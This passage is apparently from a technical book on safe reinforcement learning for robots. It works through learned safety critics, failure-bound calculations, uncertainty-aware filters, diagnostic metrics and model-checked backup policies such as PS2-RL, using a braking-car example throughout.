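Training and planning require more resources than storage. After every step, Recovery RL updates the critic on 1,000 recorded steps, so it processes a million training examples over 1,000 steps of experience. In the maze, the model-based recovery policy also computes 30,000 predicted steps to plan each recovery action, whereas the model-free policy needs one pass through a network.

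A safety index written by hand requires little besides engineering knowledge. A computer can evaluate the formula v²/6 − d almost instantly, but someone has to know the physics of braking and choose the constant 6.

### Measuring the model

Equations of motion contain numbers that somebody has to measure, such as the strength of the car's brakes. Braking tests far from any wall are cheap and safe, and averaging many of them gives a good estimate of the brakes' typical strength.

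Finding a bound that holds at every step takes more samples. Suppose a designer assumes that disturbances never reduce braking by more than 1 m/s². Even if no test step contradicts this, exceptions may still be possible. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance of an exception is below 1 in 1,000 per step, the designer needs about 3,000 independent test steps without one.

An exception rate of 1 in 1,000 steps is too high for an exploring agent, which takes many steps. For the bound to hold throughout 1,000 steps with 95 per cent probability, the chance of an exception can be at most about 1 in 19,500 per step. Confirming that rate takes about 58,000 test steps, or 1.6 hours of driving. This is slightly more steps than SQRL's pretraining for the lava task, but the test does not require any crashes.

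This calculation makes the model-based approach look better than it is, because consecutive steps on the same road are not independent and 58,000 steps on a dry road provide no evidence about a wet one.

### Why some failures are unavoidable

A learner that receives only failure labels and knows nothing else about the world cannot guarantee zero failures. Whatever action it takes first could cause a failure, and it has no evidence to rule this out. Doing nothing is also an action that can cause a failure. For example, a car on a hill can roll into a wall if the learner does nothing.

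The learner may find a safe action before it has tried every unsafe one. Suppose only one of five braking levels stops the car in time, and the learner tries them in random order. It crashes twice on average before it finds the safe level. But if it has to identify every unsafe level from labels alone, it has to crash four times.

*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) calculates how much a learner without a model has to risk, given that it cannot avoid failing. The paper's first problem has no states. The agent repeatedly chooses among K actions, M of which are unsafe, meaning they have a nonzero chance of causing a failure. It tries actions at random and permanently drops each one the first time that action causes a failure.

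This rule never drops a safe action, and it allows at most M failures. An action that fails with probability μ takes 1/μ tries on average to fail for the first time. Suppose three of ten actions are unsafe and each fails 10 per cent of the time. If the agent picks uniformly among the remaining actions, it takes about 158 rounds on average to find all three, and about 30 of those rounds use an unsafe action. If each unsafe action fails only 0.1 per cent of the time, both numbers grow a hundredfold, but there are still only three failures.

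Castellano and colleagues' formula for the expected number of rounds is at most

(M + (K − M) · log(M + 1)) / μ

for uniform choice. The logarithm has to be to base 2, which gives 170 rounds in this example. A natural logarithm would give 127, which is below the true average.

In practice, every action may carry some risk, in which case this rule would eventually drop them all. *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) had already dealt with this by letting the agent collect more evidence before it drops an action. Suppose a failure rate of 1 per cent is acceptable and anything above 5 per cent is not. The agent can drop an action once its record is 20 times more likely under a 5 per cent rate than under a 1 per cent rate. Dropping an action that fails 5 per cent of the time takes at least 73 tries on average, with about four or five failures. The chance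 of ever dropping an action that fails 1 per cent of the time is at most 5 per cent.

Finer distinctions take far more tries. If a failure rate of 4 per cent is acceptable and 5 per cent is not, the same test needs about 2,500 tries and more than 120 failures for each such action.

### Doomed states without a discount

Castellano and colleagues extend the first rule to problems with states. Their learner keeps a table of state-action pairs and initially allows them all. It rules out a pair after the pair causes a failure or leads to a state where every action is already ruled out. This lets it identify doomed states. It needs no discount factor, because it never allows a ruled-out pair again.

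They prove that the learner finds every unsafe pair in a finite expected number of tries. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that the learner can try any pair whenever it likes, and that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability ρ. The bound is

(L + 1) · N · log(N + 1) / ρ,

where N is the number of pairs and L is the longest delay between an unsafe action and the failure.

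The car's grid has 4,141 states and five braking levels, which gives 20,705 state-action pairs. Without randomness, ρ is 1. With a delay of ten steps and a base-2 logarithm, the bound is about 3.3 million tries. Castellano and colleagues admit that it is loose. Trying any pair at will is also easy only in a simulator, because on a road somebody would have to bring the car to a chosen distance and speed before every try.

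The number of crashes is much smaller, because only about 490 of the 20,705 pairs take the car into the wall within one step, and each can do so only once. The learner works out the other unsafe pairs from these. That is still a lot of crashes for a problem that a formula solves. The table treats every pair separately, so a crash at 4 m/s has no effect on the entry for 3.9 m/s. A neural network can generalise from one speed to the next, which may be why about 18 recorded failures were enough for block lifting, but this proof does not apply to neural networks.

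*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) covers agents that may take a fixed amount of damage. The state includes how much more damage the agent may take, so an acceptable action can become forbidden once the agent may take no more. Allowing three failures makes the car's table four times as large, because the agent can have zero, one, two or three left.

### Zero failures from a short history

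A learner can avoid even the first failure if it starts with the right knowledge. In *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024) ask how little data a learner needs to stay safe when the designer knows which states are safe and roughly what the actions do, but not how the system moves on its own.

Suppose the controller could set the car's speed directly, and an unknown slope added some speed of its own. At the edge of the safe set, knowing the car's current position is not enough, because whatever speed the controller picks, the slope might be steep enough to overcome it. Ray and colleagues prove that no policy can guarantee safety from a single instantaneous sample.

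Even a short history changes this. If the controller has just commanded the car to stand still and the distance is shrinking at 0.5 m/s, the slope must be adding 0.5 m/s. Commanding 0.6 m/s in reverse then makes the distance grow at 0.1 m/s. If the motor delivers between 80 and 120 per cent of the command, the controller can command 0.75 m/s to guarantee at least 0.6 m/s. It never has to learn how the slope varies along the road, because it measures the effect again at the next instant.

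Ray and colleagues' safety correction works for systems with many state variables. The amount of history it needs does not grow with the number of variables, whereas methods that first learn the dynamics need at least one sample per variable. In a simulation of a turning vehicle with four state variables, a policy trained with this correction never left the safe set. Constrained policy optimization learned about as fast but left the safe set during training.

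The theorem has strong assumptions:

- Time is continuous and there is no random noise.
- The designer knows a smooth function that marks the safe set.
- The designer knows in which directions the actions push the state, and has upper and lower limits on how strongly.
- The actions can push every state variable independently, as hard as necessary.

The last assumption excludes the ordinary car, whose state has two variables, distance and speed, because the brakes act directly only on speed. A system that meets the assumption has no doomed states, because the controller can reverse any motion at once. The theorem therefore removes the need to know the dynamics only in systems where safety requires no look-ahead. Ray and colleagues suggest a wider safety margin when the actions have limits, but the proof does not establish how wide it has to be.

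### Starting from a safe policy

Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) object in *Safe-Support Q-Learning* that safety critics need unsafe transitions to learn. Their agent collects data only with a *behaviour policy* that already stays in the safe set. This policy doesn't have to be good at the task, but it has to be random enough to try different safe actions. The designer can build it from an existing controller or fit it to recordings that contain no unsafe states.

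The difficulty is that the agent never learns what unsafe actions lead to. Suppose the behaviour policy always brakes in some state, and the task critic correctly gives braking a value of 2. Coasting is untested there, and the critic guesses 3. Ordinary Q-learning would use the 3 as the value of that state. Lim and colleagues instead use

τ · ln( Σ π(a) · exp(Q(s, a)/τ) ),

where π(a) is the behaviour policy's probability of action a, and τ controls how far the result may depart from that policy. They add a small probability to every action in this formula, though not to the policy that collects the data. With 0.995 for braking, 0.005 for coasting and τ = 1, the state's value is 2.01, so the wrong guess has almost no effect.

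The final policy chooses actions in proportion to π(a) · exp(Q(s, a)/τ). In this example it would still coast 1.3 per cent of the time. If the critic's estimate for coasting were 10, it would coast 94 per cent of the time. Collecting data is therefore safe if the behaviour policy is safe, but the safety of the final policy also depends on the critic's errors on untried actions.

Lim and colleagues tested the method on two small problems: FrozenLake, a grid of 16 squares, and CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole. On FrozenLake, the agent learned a better policy than the one that collected its data, and learned it faster than ordinary Q-learning did on the same kind of data. But FrozenLake gives a reward only for reaching the goal, so an untested action keeps a value of 0, the worst possible value. In Recovery RL's block-lifting task, where each step gives a reward of -1, a value of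 0 would be the best possible value for an untested action.

On CartPole, the method did well with behaviour policies built from a controller. Its performance was limited with continuous actions and a behaviour policy fitted to recordings, and Lim and colleagues attribute this to an imperfect estimate of the behaviour policy. They also acknowledge that staying strictly inside the safe set may be hard in some environments, and that their formulation allows a small probability of unsafe visits in practice.

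This approach relies on engineering knowledge instead of learning from failures. It suits a factory that has run a cautious controller for years and wants a faster one, but it offers little to someone with a new robot and no controller. Developing the existing controller may also have involved failures.

### Comparing totals

None of the experiments described so far measures all four quantities for both a learned critic and a computed safe set on the same task. Srinivasan et al. and Thananjeyan et al. compare their methods with other learning methods. Murali et al. report computing time and violations for two ways to grow a safe set, but their comparison doesn't include a safety critic.

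Even comparisons between learning methods depend on whether we count the recorded failures that Recovery RL uses, because some other methods don't need any. In the earlier invented example, 900 successes and 9 failures gave a ratio of 90. If those counts came from the block-lifting task and we added its 363 recorded failures, the ratio would drop to 2.4. With only 18 recorded failures, it would be 32. Counting all the recorded failures against one task overstates how many that task needs if the same recordings serve ten tasks, but leaving them out makes Recovery RL appear to need fewer failures than it does.

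Navigation 1 would be a good environment for a fair test. Its state is a two-dimensional position, and its equations of motion are linear with a little random noise. A grid of 100 by 100 points would cover it, and a computer could finish hundreds of sweeps in under a second. The designer would need to know where the obstacles are and choose a bound on the noise. Thananjeyan and colleagues already used the obstacles' positions when collecting data, to steer the agent into the nearest one.

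A grid over the surgical robot's camera images would be too large to compute. Each image has 48 × 64 pixels with three colour values each, or 9,216 numbers, so even two grid points per number would make 2⁹²¹⁶ points. A designer could instead compute a safe set for the position of the robot's tip, but would then need a reliable way to extract that position and the obstacles' positions from the image.

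## How do learned safety functions fail in practice?

If a car with a learned filter hits a wall, the crash alone doesn't show which part of the filter failed. The safety critic may have accepted a dangerous action, or it may have rejected the action and the recovery policy then failed to stop the car. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore measured the share of Recovery RL's constraint violations that occurred while the recovery policy was already in control (see table).

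| Task | Model-free recovery | Model-based recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Object Extraction | 95% | 98% |
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Image Maze | 72% | 58% |
| Object Extraction with a moving obstacle | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot | 0% | not run |

### Danger seen but not escaped

In Object Extraction (the block-lifting task) and Maze, the critic had usually detected the danger before a violation occurred, but the recovery policy could not prevent it. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging, because a robot with a poor recovery policy could call a human supervisor instead.

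A supervisor can help only if the alarm comes early enough. Thananjeyan and colleagues point out that their breakdown counts a late alarm as an error of the recovery policy. If the filter first rejects coasting when the car is 1.9 m from the wall at 4 m/s, even full braking ends in a crash at 0.9 m/s. If the filter rejects coasting at 2.3 m, full braking would prevent the crash, but the car hits the wall at 1.5 m/s if the recovery policy brakes at only 3 m/s². The breakdown counts both crashes as errors of the recovery policy. Late alarms are plausible in Recovery RL because discounting shortens the look-ahead, to only two steps in Maze.

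A simulator can help show whether a failure came from the recovery policy or from a filter that intervened too late. The designer resets the simulator to the state in which the filter first rejected an action and searches for a sequence of actions that avoids the failure. If the search finds one, the recovery policy was at fault. If a thorough search finds none, the filter probably intervened too late.

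The percentages also depend on how many failures the recovery policy prevents. Suppose a critic flags 95 of 100 dangerous situations. If the recovery policy prevents none of the failures, it is active in 95 per cent of the violations. If it prevents 90, ten violations remain and it is active in five of them, or 50 per cent, although the critic is equally good. The lower figure for model-based recovery with the moving obstacle may therefore mean that its planner prevented more of the failures the critic predicted, and doesn't show that the critic was worse.

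One remedy is to train the recovery policy on examples of successful escapes. *SEVI* (2026), a method for reinforcement learning on real robots, uses recordings of a person steering the robot by remote control near the edge of failure, with 150 recordings for each simulated task and 200 for the hardware task. The recovery policy can then learn from more than the critic's scores, but only where a person can perform the escape.

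A filter can also act too late because it computes too slowly. Tabbara and colleagues run their filter for two-armed robots 25 times a second, which leaves 40 milliseconds per decision, but each decision takes 73 milliseconds on their hardware. This does no harm in their simulated tests if the simulator pauses until the filter finishes, but a car moving at 4 m/s would travel 29 cm in those 73 milliseconds.

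### Danger not seen

On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was not active during any of the violations, and Thananjeyan and colleagues conclude that the critic's quality is the bottleneck. The critic probably failed to detect from a 48 × 64 pixel image that the tip was about to touch an obstacle. A longer look-ahead would probably not help, because the published settings (γ = 0.55, ε = 0.05) already let the critic flag a violation about five steps ahead, and the robot's actions are small changes of position, so it can usually stop at the next step.

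The moving obstacle, a second arm that moves back and forth through the workspace, caused both faults. The critic has to predict this arm's motion as well as the robot's. Even with the model-based version's look-ahead of eight steps, the critic missed almost three quarters of the violations. More recorded collisions help if the critic was trained on too few, but if its input doesn't show which way the arm is moving, the input has to change.

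### Why training finds the critic's errors

Even a critic that does well on recorded data can do badly during exploration, because the task policy changes which actions it proposes. Suppose there are 50 fast but dangerous ways to approach a wall, and the critic flags 49 of them. The filter replaces those 49 with braking, so they earn little reward. The fiftieth passes the filter and earns the full reward for speed whenever it doesn't end in a crash, so training makes the policy propose it more often. The critic misses 2 per cent of the dangerous actions on a test set that contains all 50 equally often, but it misses a larger share during exploration as the policy shifts towards the fiftieth.

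This can happen even if the policy has no information about the critic, because the policy only needs to seek reward among the actions that the filter allows. In Recovery RL, the critic can learn from each crash, so an error of this kind may cause one or more crashes before the critic corrects it. SQRL's critic stays fixed during fine-tuning, so the error remains.

The errors are likely to be largest where the critic has little data, and Tabbara and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They trained five versions of their filter, each on a different four of their five robots, and tested each version on all five, so every robot appears on both sides of the comparison. On average, the filter replaced 13.2 per cent of actions on robots from the training set but only 9.2 per cent on the robot left out, although more of the episodes with that robot ended in a collision. Versions trained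 on a single robot replaced 11.2 per cent of actions on that robot and 5.6 per cent on the other four, where the collision rate was 54.4 per cent, compared with 37.6 per cent on the training robot. The figures vary widely between versions, but a filter that allowed for unfamiliar situations should have intervened more often on the unfamiliar robots.

World models, which predict the next compressed description of a scene, can also cause a safety filter to miss danger. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car that must avoid two regions, one of which it never enters in the training data. When the world model predicts a path into the unvisited region, the predicted car suddenly jumps out of it to a safe place. A filter trained on such predictions learns to treat driving into that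 region as harmless.

### Treating unfamiliar situations as dangerous

Seo and colleagues' remedy is to count a prediction as a failure if the model is too unsure of it. They train several networks to predict the next compressed description, each of which outputs a bell curve, and measure how much the networks disagree:

u = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions.

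Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. If the outcome is random but its distribution is well known, all the networks predict the same wide curve, so the two terms are equal and u is 0. If the networks lack data, they tend to predict different curves, and u is large. For example, if two networks each predict the car's next distance from the wall with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, u is 0 when both predict 1.6 m. When one predicts 1.3 m and the other 1.7 m, u is about 0.67 under Seo and colleagues' version of entropy, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two networks.

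The uncertainty then becomes part of the distance to failure:

new ℓ = min( ℓ, κ · (u_max − u) ).

u_max is the largest acceptable disagreement, and κ is a positive scale factor. The new ℓ is negative if the state is a known failure or if the disagreement exceeds u_max. Seo and colleagues run the discounted margin recursion with this ℓ, so the filter also rejects actions from which the robot could no longer avoid an unfamiliar situation. If the car has no data from the last half metre before the wall, for example, an ideal filter of this kind would keep it 2.5 m away at 4 m/s instead of 2 m.

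The filter blocks familiar actions if u_max is too low and lets unfamiliar ones through if it is too high. Seo and colleagues set u_max by *conformal prediction*, which picks a threshold from held-out data. They can't collect examples of every unfamiliar situation, so they use only familiar recordings and choose u_max so that, say, at least 95 per cent of familiar steps stay below it. This limits how often the filter mistakes a familiar step for an unfamiliar one, but not how often it accepts an unfamiliar step, which is the error that leads to crashes. If all the networks make the same wrong prediction, u is small and the filter accepts the step.

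Seo and colleagues tested the filter on three camera-based tasks in simulation and on a real robot arm, including one where a person steers the arm to play Jenga. They report that it detected potential danger early and reliably proposed safe, familiar actions. These tests start from a fixed set of recordings, but in safe exploration the agent has to gather new data. It can't do that if the filter always rejects unfamiliar actions, so the car in the example could never learn to park closer than half a metre.

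*SEVI* checks each action's predicted risk and uncertainty, taking the higher of two critics' values for each measure. It sets a threshold for both measures before training, using 50 successful and 50 failed runs, and keeps the thresholds fixed. Changing both thresholds by 20 per cent changed the success rate by less than 8, 9 and 5 per cent in its three tasks, so they don't need to be exact for the robot to complete its tasks. This test doesn't measure how well the thresholds detect danger after the task policy has changed its behaviour, which is uncertain because the 100 runs were collected before training.

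### Too much caution

A critic that overestimates danger can stay wrong for longer than one that underestimates it. A crash eventually reveals an underestimate, but if the filter blocks a harmless action, the agent never sees that it was harmless. Srinivasan and colleagues met this problem early in SQRL's training, when the critic predicted that most actions would fail, so they left the mask out of the critic's training targets.

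Penalties for failure can have the same effect without a filter. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to cross a grid-world island, where stepping into water brought a penalty and ended the episode. After early failures, the agent gave almost every action a low value, even away from water. It learned to step back and forth between two or three squares near the start until the episode ended at 100 steps. An agent that also received its distance to the nearest water explored more of the island and learned to reach the goal.

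Since most agents don't receive such a distance, Mani and colleagues train a network to predict it. After each episode, they label every state with the number of steps until an unsafe state, up to a fixed horizon. The network learns the probability of each step count. If three of ten visits to a state led to a crash four steps later and the other seven led to no crash within the horizon, the output is 0.3 for four steps and 0.7 for no crash. The agent receives this distribution as part of its state. Unlike a discounted score, the distribution distinguishes a certain crash in the distant future from a small chance of an immediate one.

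The network learns from the agent's past experience under many policies and doesn't block any actions. Mani and colleagues added it to four existing algorithms and tested each on four simulated tasks, with five runs per combination. Failures or costs during training fell in all 16 comparisons, and task performance rose in 15. With constrained policy optimization, for instance, a simulated robot hand turning a pen dropped it 4,797 times instead of 6,667, and its return rose from 4,154 to 7,176. The method makes learning more efficient, but thousands of failures during training are still too many for most real robots.

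The gain seems to depend on what information about danger the agent receives. Adding only the expected likelihood of failure under the current policy didn't improve constrained policy optimization, which already estimates future cost. Adding a distribution learned from the current policy's episodes helped, though less than adding one learned from a longer history. Mani and colleagues also tested the conservative safety critic, which met the safety limits better than the other method in that comparison but performed poorly at the task. It learned faster with the extra input.

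The predicted distances also have a limited look-ahead. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long one-way track that ends in an unsafe state. An agent at the entrance can no longer avoid failure, but the network rates the entrance as fairly safe because the failure is many steps away.

A camera-based safety filter can be too cautious because of how its network compresses the image. Suppose the compressed description contains a car's distance from the wall but not its speed. At 1 m from the wall, cars moving at 2 m/s and 4 m/s then look identical, so any threshold that rejects the fast car also rejects the slow one. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) measures this kind of overlap between safe and dangerous actions in three designs. The design with a separate network that encodes the scene for safety had the least overlap, rejected the fewest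 safe actions and reached the most goals. A designer whose filter rejects too much may therefore need a better description of the scene more than a different threshold.

### Task and recovery policies at odds

A task policy and a recovery policy can each work as intended and still keep a robot from reaching its goal. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yuan and Ren, 2023) describes a robot whose goal lies behind an obstacle. The task policy drives the robot straight toward the goal until the critic rejects an action. The recovery policy then backs the robot away, the task policy drives it forward again, and the robot moves back and forth in the same spot. This sometimes continued after training had converged.

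Their method, TU-Recovery, first trains a critic on a policy that acts at random, then trains a recovery policy to keep that critic's score low, and only then trains the task policy. To prevent the back-and-forth motion, they add an extra reward:

α · f(risk) · (a · a_rec).

Here a is the task policy's action and a_rec is the recovery policy's action. Their dot product is positive when they point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposite ones. The function f rises smoothly from near 0 at low risk to near 1 at high risk, and α sets the size of the reward. Suppose an obstacle lies between the agent and a goal to the east, and the recovery policy moves one unit west. In a risky state, moving one unit east earns −α, moving one unit west earns +α, and moving north earns 0. The policy therefore loses reward for moving toward the obstacle but not for going around it.

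Wang, Yuan and Ren tested two forms of f in a navigation task with randomly placed starts and goals. Averaged over training, the ratio of reward to cost was 1.32 without any safety measures, 2.56 with TU-Recovery and about 2.67 with either form of the extra reward. The extra reward thus added little while the filter was on. It made more difference when they switched the filter off after training:

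| Training method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | 22.1 | 15.8 |
| TU-Recovery | 23.7 | 8.0 |
| TU-Recovery, first form of f | 22.2 | 4.3 |
| TU-Recovery, second form of f | 22.6 | 5.8 |

The task policy had itself learned to avoid some of the danger, whereas relabelling in Recovery RL removes much of the incentive to do so. These numbers don't measure how often the robot got stuck. Counting the switches between the two policies that brought no progress towards the goal would measure this directly.

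In the same experiments, Wang, Yuan and Ren replaced a critic that predicted the outcomes of random behaviour with one that predicted those of a trained recovery policy. The agent then earned less reward and incurred more cost. Zhang and colleagues, however, had found that predicting the recovery policy's future made their filter less intrusive and usually better at the task. The results may differ because a good recovery policy rarely fails, so a critic trained on its behaviour has few failures to learn from, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained their critic on recorded data.

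A filter can also push the task policy into states it has never learned to handle. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) studies this in vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that take camera images and written instructions and learn from demonstrations. When the filter changes an action, the robot may reach a state that no demonstration covers, and the policy's next proposal may be poor. The suggested remedy is to collect more varied demonstrations. An agent that learns with the filter on has less of this problem, because its data include the results of the filter's corrections.

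### When the dynamics change

SQRL still worked when Srinivasan and colleagues increased foot friction by 25 per cent, which suggests that a critic can remain useful after the dynamics change. They report that SQRL also learned safely when they randomised the friction and the masses of the robot's body and legs. However, the fall rates they quote come from the test with a faster walking speed.

Testing a safety filter under a single change in friction gives weak evidence about its robustness, because the direction of the change matters. If a car's braking deceleration improves from 4 to 5 m/s², the car can stop from 4 m/s in 1.6 m, and a filter that still requires 2 m is only too cautious. If the deceleration drops to 3 m/s², the car needs about 2.7 m, and the same filter lets it crash. Friction affects a walking robot in less obvious ways, so a useful test would raise and lower friction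 and report the falls at each setting.

The designer can detect such a change during operation by comparing predicted with observed motion. If a filter's model predicts that one step of full braking will slow the car from 4 to 3.6 m/s, but the car slows only to 3.7, its brakes are weaker than the model assumes. *When World Models Lie* (2026) uses errors like this to adjust a filter as it runs. The method estimates how large the world model's prediction errors currently are and evaluates each action by the worst outcome that errors of that size allow. In simulation and on hardware, the method was safer than existing ones. However, it can allow for an error only after observing one, and it provides no formal safety guarantee. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026) likewise argues that filters have to adapt in real time, because learned safety values don't generalise easily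 to new conditions.

The filter can also invalidate its own calibration. A theorem in *When World Models Lie* assumes that the calibration runs resemble the runs in operation. If the filter triggers hard braking but no calibration run includes it, the prediction errors during hard braking may be larger than the calibration suggests.

### What to measure

The *missed-danger rate* is the share of dangerous proposals that the filter accepts. To check whether a proposal is dangerous, the designer can copy the state in a simulator, carry out the proposed action and search for a way to avoid failure afterwards. The proposals should come from the current task policy, since training steers the policy towards the critic's errors. Even if a filter detects the danger in all of 50 independent failed runs, its true missed-danger rate could still be almost 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

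The *false-alarm rate* is the share of safe proposals that the filter rejects. The designer needs to know it at the same threshold as the missed-danger rate, because a filter can bring either rate to zero by accepting or rejecting every proposal. When danger is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can restrict the agent unnecessarily. Suppose 100 of 10,000 proposals are dangerous, and the filter catches 95 per cent of them but also rejects 5 per cent of the safe ones. It then makes 590 interventions, of which 495 are unnecessary, and still lets five dangerous actions through.

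*Calibration near the threshold* shows whether the scores are accurate where they determine which actions are accepted. Most actions are far from danger, so even a critic that always outputs 0 can have a small average error. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.7, the designer could collect 400 accepted actions that scored about 0.09 and see what followed. If only 120 of them led to a crash, each two steps later, the correct average score is 0.3 × 0.49, or about 0.15. This is above ε, so the critic accepts actions that it should reject. The comparison is valid only if the agent then follows the policy for which the scores are defined. Checking scores just above the threshold requires a simulator or a setting where failures do little harm, because the filter normally blocks those actions.

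The *intervention rate*, the share of actions that the filter replaces, is the easiest measure to record, even on a real robot. It should be plotted alongside the number of failures throughout training. If both fall, the task policy is probably learning to propose safer actions. If the intervention rate falls while failures rise, the policy has probably moved towards actions whose danger the critic underestimates. A rate that stays high may mean that the critic is too cautious, that the two policies conflict, or that the task policy has learned to rely on the filter to avoid danger.

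## Can a learned safety function be given a model-based guarantee?

A filter with learned parts can be provably safe if the proof doesn't depend on those parts being accurate. For example, an agent can learn only how to escape from danger, and use a known model to check at every step that the escape would work. If the equations of motion are unknown, the agent can learn a model and track how large the model's error might be. A designer can also test a finished safety function on many random cases and calculate how often it might still fail.

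### Checking a learned escape by simulation

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) describes PS2-RL, which uses a known model to check a learned escape. The method starts from a *base set*, a small region around an equilibrium where a simple controller provably keeps the system safe. For the car, the base set could be the states in which it is parked. Outside the base set, a learned *backup policy* tries to steer the system into it.

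Before the agent acts, the filter simulates the backup policy for a fixed time T. A state is acceptable if the simulated path avoids every failure and ends in the base set. Its score is the smaller of the minimum margin along the path and the margin by which the path ends inside the base set. Hans and colleagues also judged actions by what a backup policy would do next. They had to estimate the outcome from data, while PS2-RL computes it from the equations of motion.

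Suppose the backup policy has learned to brake at only 3 m/s², although the brakes can deliver 4 m/s². At 3 m from the wall and 4 m/s, the simulated car stops after 2.67 m, so the filter accepts the state. If the car coasted for one step, it would be 2.6 m from the wall and the simulated car would hit it, so the filter intervenes. With a better backup policy, the filter would have let the car coast further.

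The guarantee holds for any backup policy, however badly trained, so the policy needs no certificate of its own. If the policy's simulated path from the current state leads safely to the base set, the agent can follow that path for one step, and the rest of the path still leads there. The next state is therefore acceptable too, and the same argument applies at every later step. For example, if the base set is a parking spot, a backup policy that never brakes would fail every simulation that starts outside it, so the agent would never leave the spot and would not crash.

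The time T also limits the set. The car needs one second to stop from 4 m/s, so with T = 0.5 seconds the filter would reject every speed above 2 m/s. A longer T enlarges the set but requires more computation at each step.

### Training the escape and the task

The backup policy should reach the base set from as many states as possible within T. Yun and colleagues train it with the recursion

Q = 1 in the base set, Q = 0 in a failure state, and Q = β · Q(next state) elsewhere.

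This resembles the safety critic's recursion, but it scores successful arrivals instead of failures. An arrival after N steps scores βᴺ. With β = 0.9, braking fully from 4 m/s takes 10 steps and scores 0.35, while braking at 3 m/s² takes 14 steps and scores 0.23, so training favours the stronger braking.

The backup policy then stays fixed while the task policy trains. If the task policy proposes an action that breaks the safety conditions, the filter replaces it with the closest action that meets them. The safety conditions are barrier conditions, as in the chapter on known models, applied to every point of the simulated path. In the quadrotor test described below, the filter checks 101 points, which, together with the motor limits, gives 110 linear conditions on four control inputs.

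The replacement step is differentiable, so the training algorithm can calculate how a change in the proposed action would change the executed one. This doesn't help the car while the filter is overriding it, because proposals to coast or to brake gently both result in the same braking. A drone has several control inputs, so even then it can learn which allowed action best serves the task.

### Tests on a unicycle and a quadrotor

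The first test uses a simulated vehicle whose state variables are sideways position, speed and heading. It must follow a path that swings 2.5 m to either side while staying within 1.8 m of the centre. If it followed the path exactly where allowed and otherwise drove along the boundary, its typical sideways error would be about 0.35 m over whole periods of the path.

In the second test, a quadrotor with ten state variables has to fly a vertical loop that reaches 3.5 m, although the ceiling is at 3 m. Ten variables are well beyond the practical limit of six for grid methods.

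Yun and colleagues trained each method with ten random seeds and ran 1,000 test episodes per seed. The table gives the root-mean-square tracking error, averaged over the middle half of the seeds, and the share of all episodes that had no violation.

| Method | Unicycle error | Unicycle safe | Quadrotor error | Quadrotor safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |
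| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m | 100% |
| Control barrier filter | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m | 100% |
| Model predictive shielding | 0.68 m | 97.8% | 1.99 m | 100% |
| Large penalty for violations | 1.11 m | 100% | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
| Small penalty for violations | 0.53 m | 1.8% | 1.00 m | 47.3% |
| Lagrangian penalty | 0.52 m | 30.0% | 1.94 m | 58.6% |
| Constrained policy optimization | 2.51 m | 64.2% | 10.62 m | 70.0% |

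Several other methods were also safe in every episode, so the clearest advantage of PS2-RL is its lower tracking error. Much of that advantage comes from the learned backup policy. Near the ceiling, it could recover from 69.3 per cent of the relevant states, compared with 35.5 per cent for the hand-designed policy. For the unicycle, a learned backup policy with a longer T covered 98 per cent of the maximal safe set on the slice that Yun and colleagues checked, at a speed of 5 m/s.

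The comparison with the barrier filter on the quadrotor is less informative because the filter could only adjust the thrust, while PS2-RL could also turn the quadrotor to avoid the ceiling.

When Yun and colleagues removed the filter after training, no quadrotor episode was safe. The task policy had therefore learned to depend on the filter, which can also happen in Recovery RL. When they trained the task policy without the filter and added it afterwards, every episode was safe, but the tracking errors were 41 to 45 per cent larger.

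The safety proof covers any task policy, including an untrained one, so the agent is safe from the first step of task training. But it assumes the dynamics are deterministic and known, either as equations or as a differentiable simulator. It also assumes the agent starts in an acceptable state and that the filter acts often enough. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics, cameras and hardware tests to future work.

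### Planning for many possible models

If the dynamics are unknown, the agent can require a policy to be safe under every model that might be correct. There are usually infinitely many such models, so *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws a finite number from a Gaussian process and requires the policy to be safe under every sampled model.

Suppose the sampled models of the car brake at 3.4, 3.8, 4.1 and 4.6 m/s². At 4 m/s, a policy that stops the car in all four models has to start braking 2.35 m from the wall. If the real car brakes at only 3.3 m/s², it needs 2.42 m, so this policy starts braking 7 cm too late. The method allows for such gaps by tightening the safety limit. As data come in, it also moves each sample into the range that is still plausible. If the data narrow that range to between 3.7 and 4.2 m/s², the weakest sample moves up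 to 3.7 m/s² and the required distance falls to 2.16 m.

In the theorem, a policy is safe if the expected total cost of an episode stays below a limit d, so individual episodes can still exceed d. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, where the designer chooses the confidence level δ, every policy the agent tries is safe in this sense. The proof assumes that the designer has a prior model with a known bound on its error, and that at least one policy is safe under every model the prior allows.

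The proof also needs enough samples for at least one to be within a distance ζ of the true dynamics everywhere. Let q be the probability that a random function from the prior stays within ζ of its mean, let n be the number of state variables and let B be the bound on the prior's error. A single sample is then close enough with probability at least

p = (q · e^(−B²/2))ⁿ,

and the required number of samples is ln δ / ln(1 − p). With q = 0.1, B = 1 and δ = 0.05, a system with two variables needs 813 samples, but one with ten variables needs more than four trillion.

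A value of 0.1 for q is probably far too optimistic, because ζ has to be tiny. The theorem tightens the limit d by

ζ · √n · H² · C / σ,

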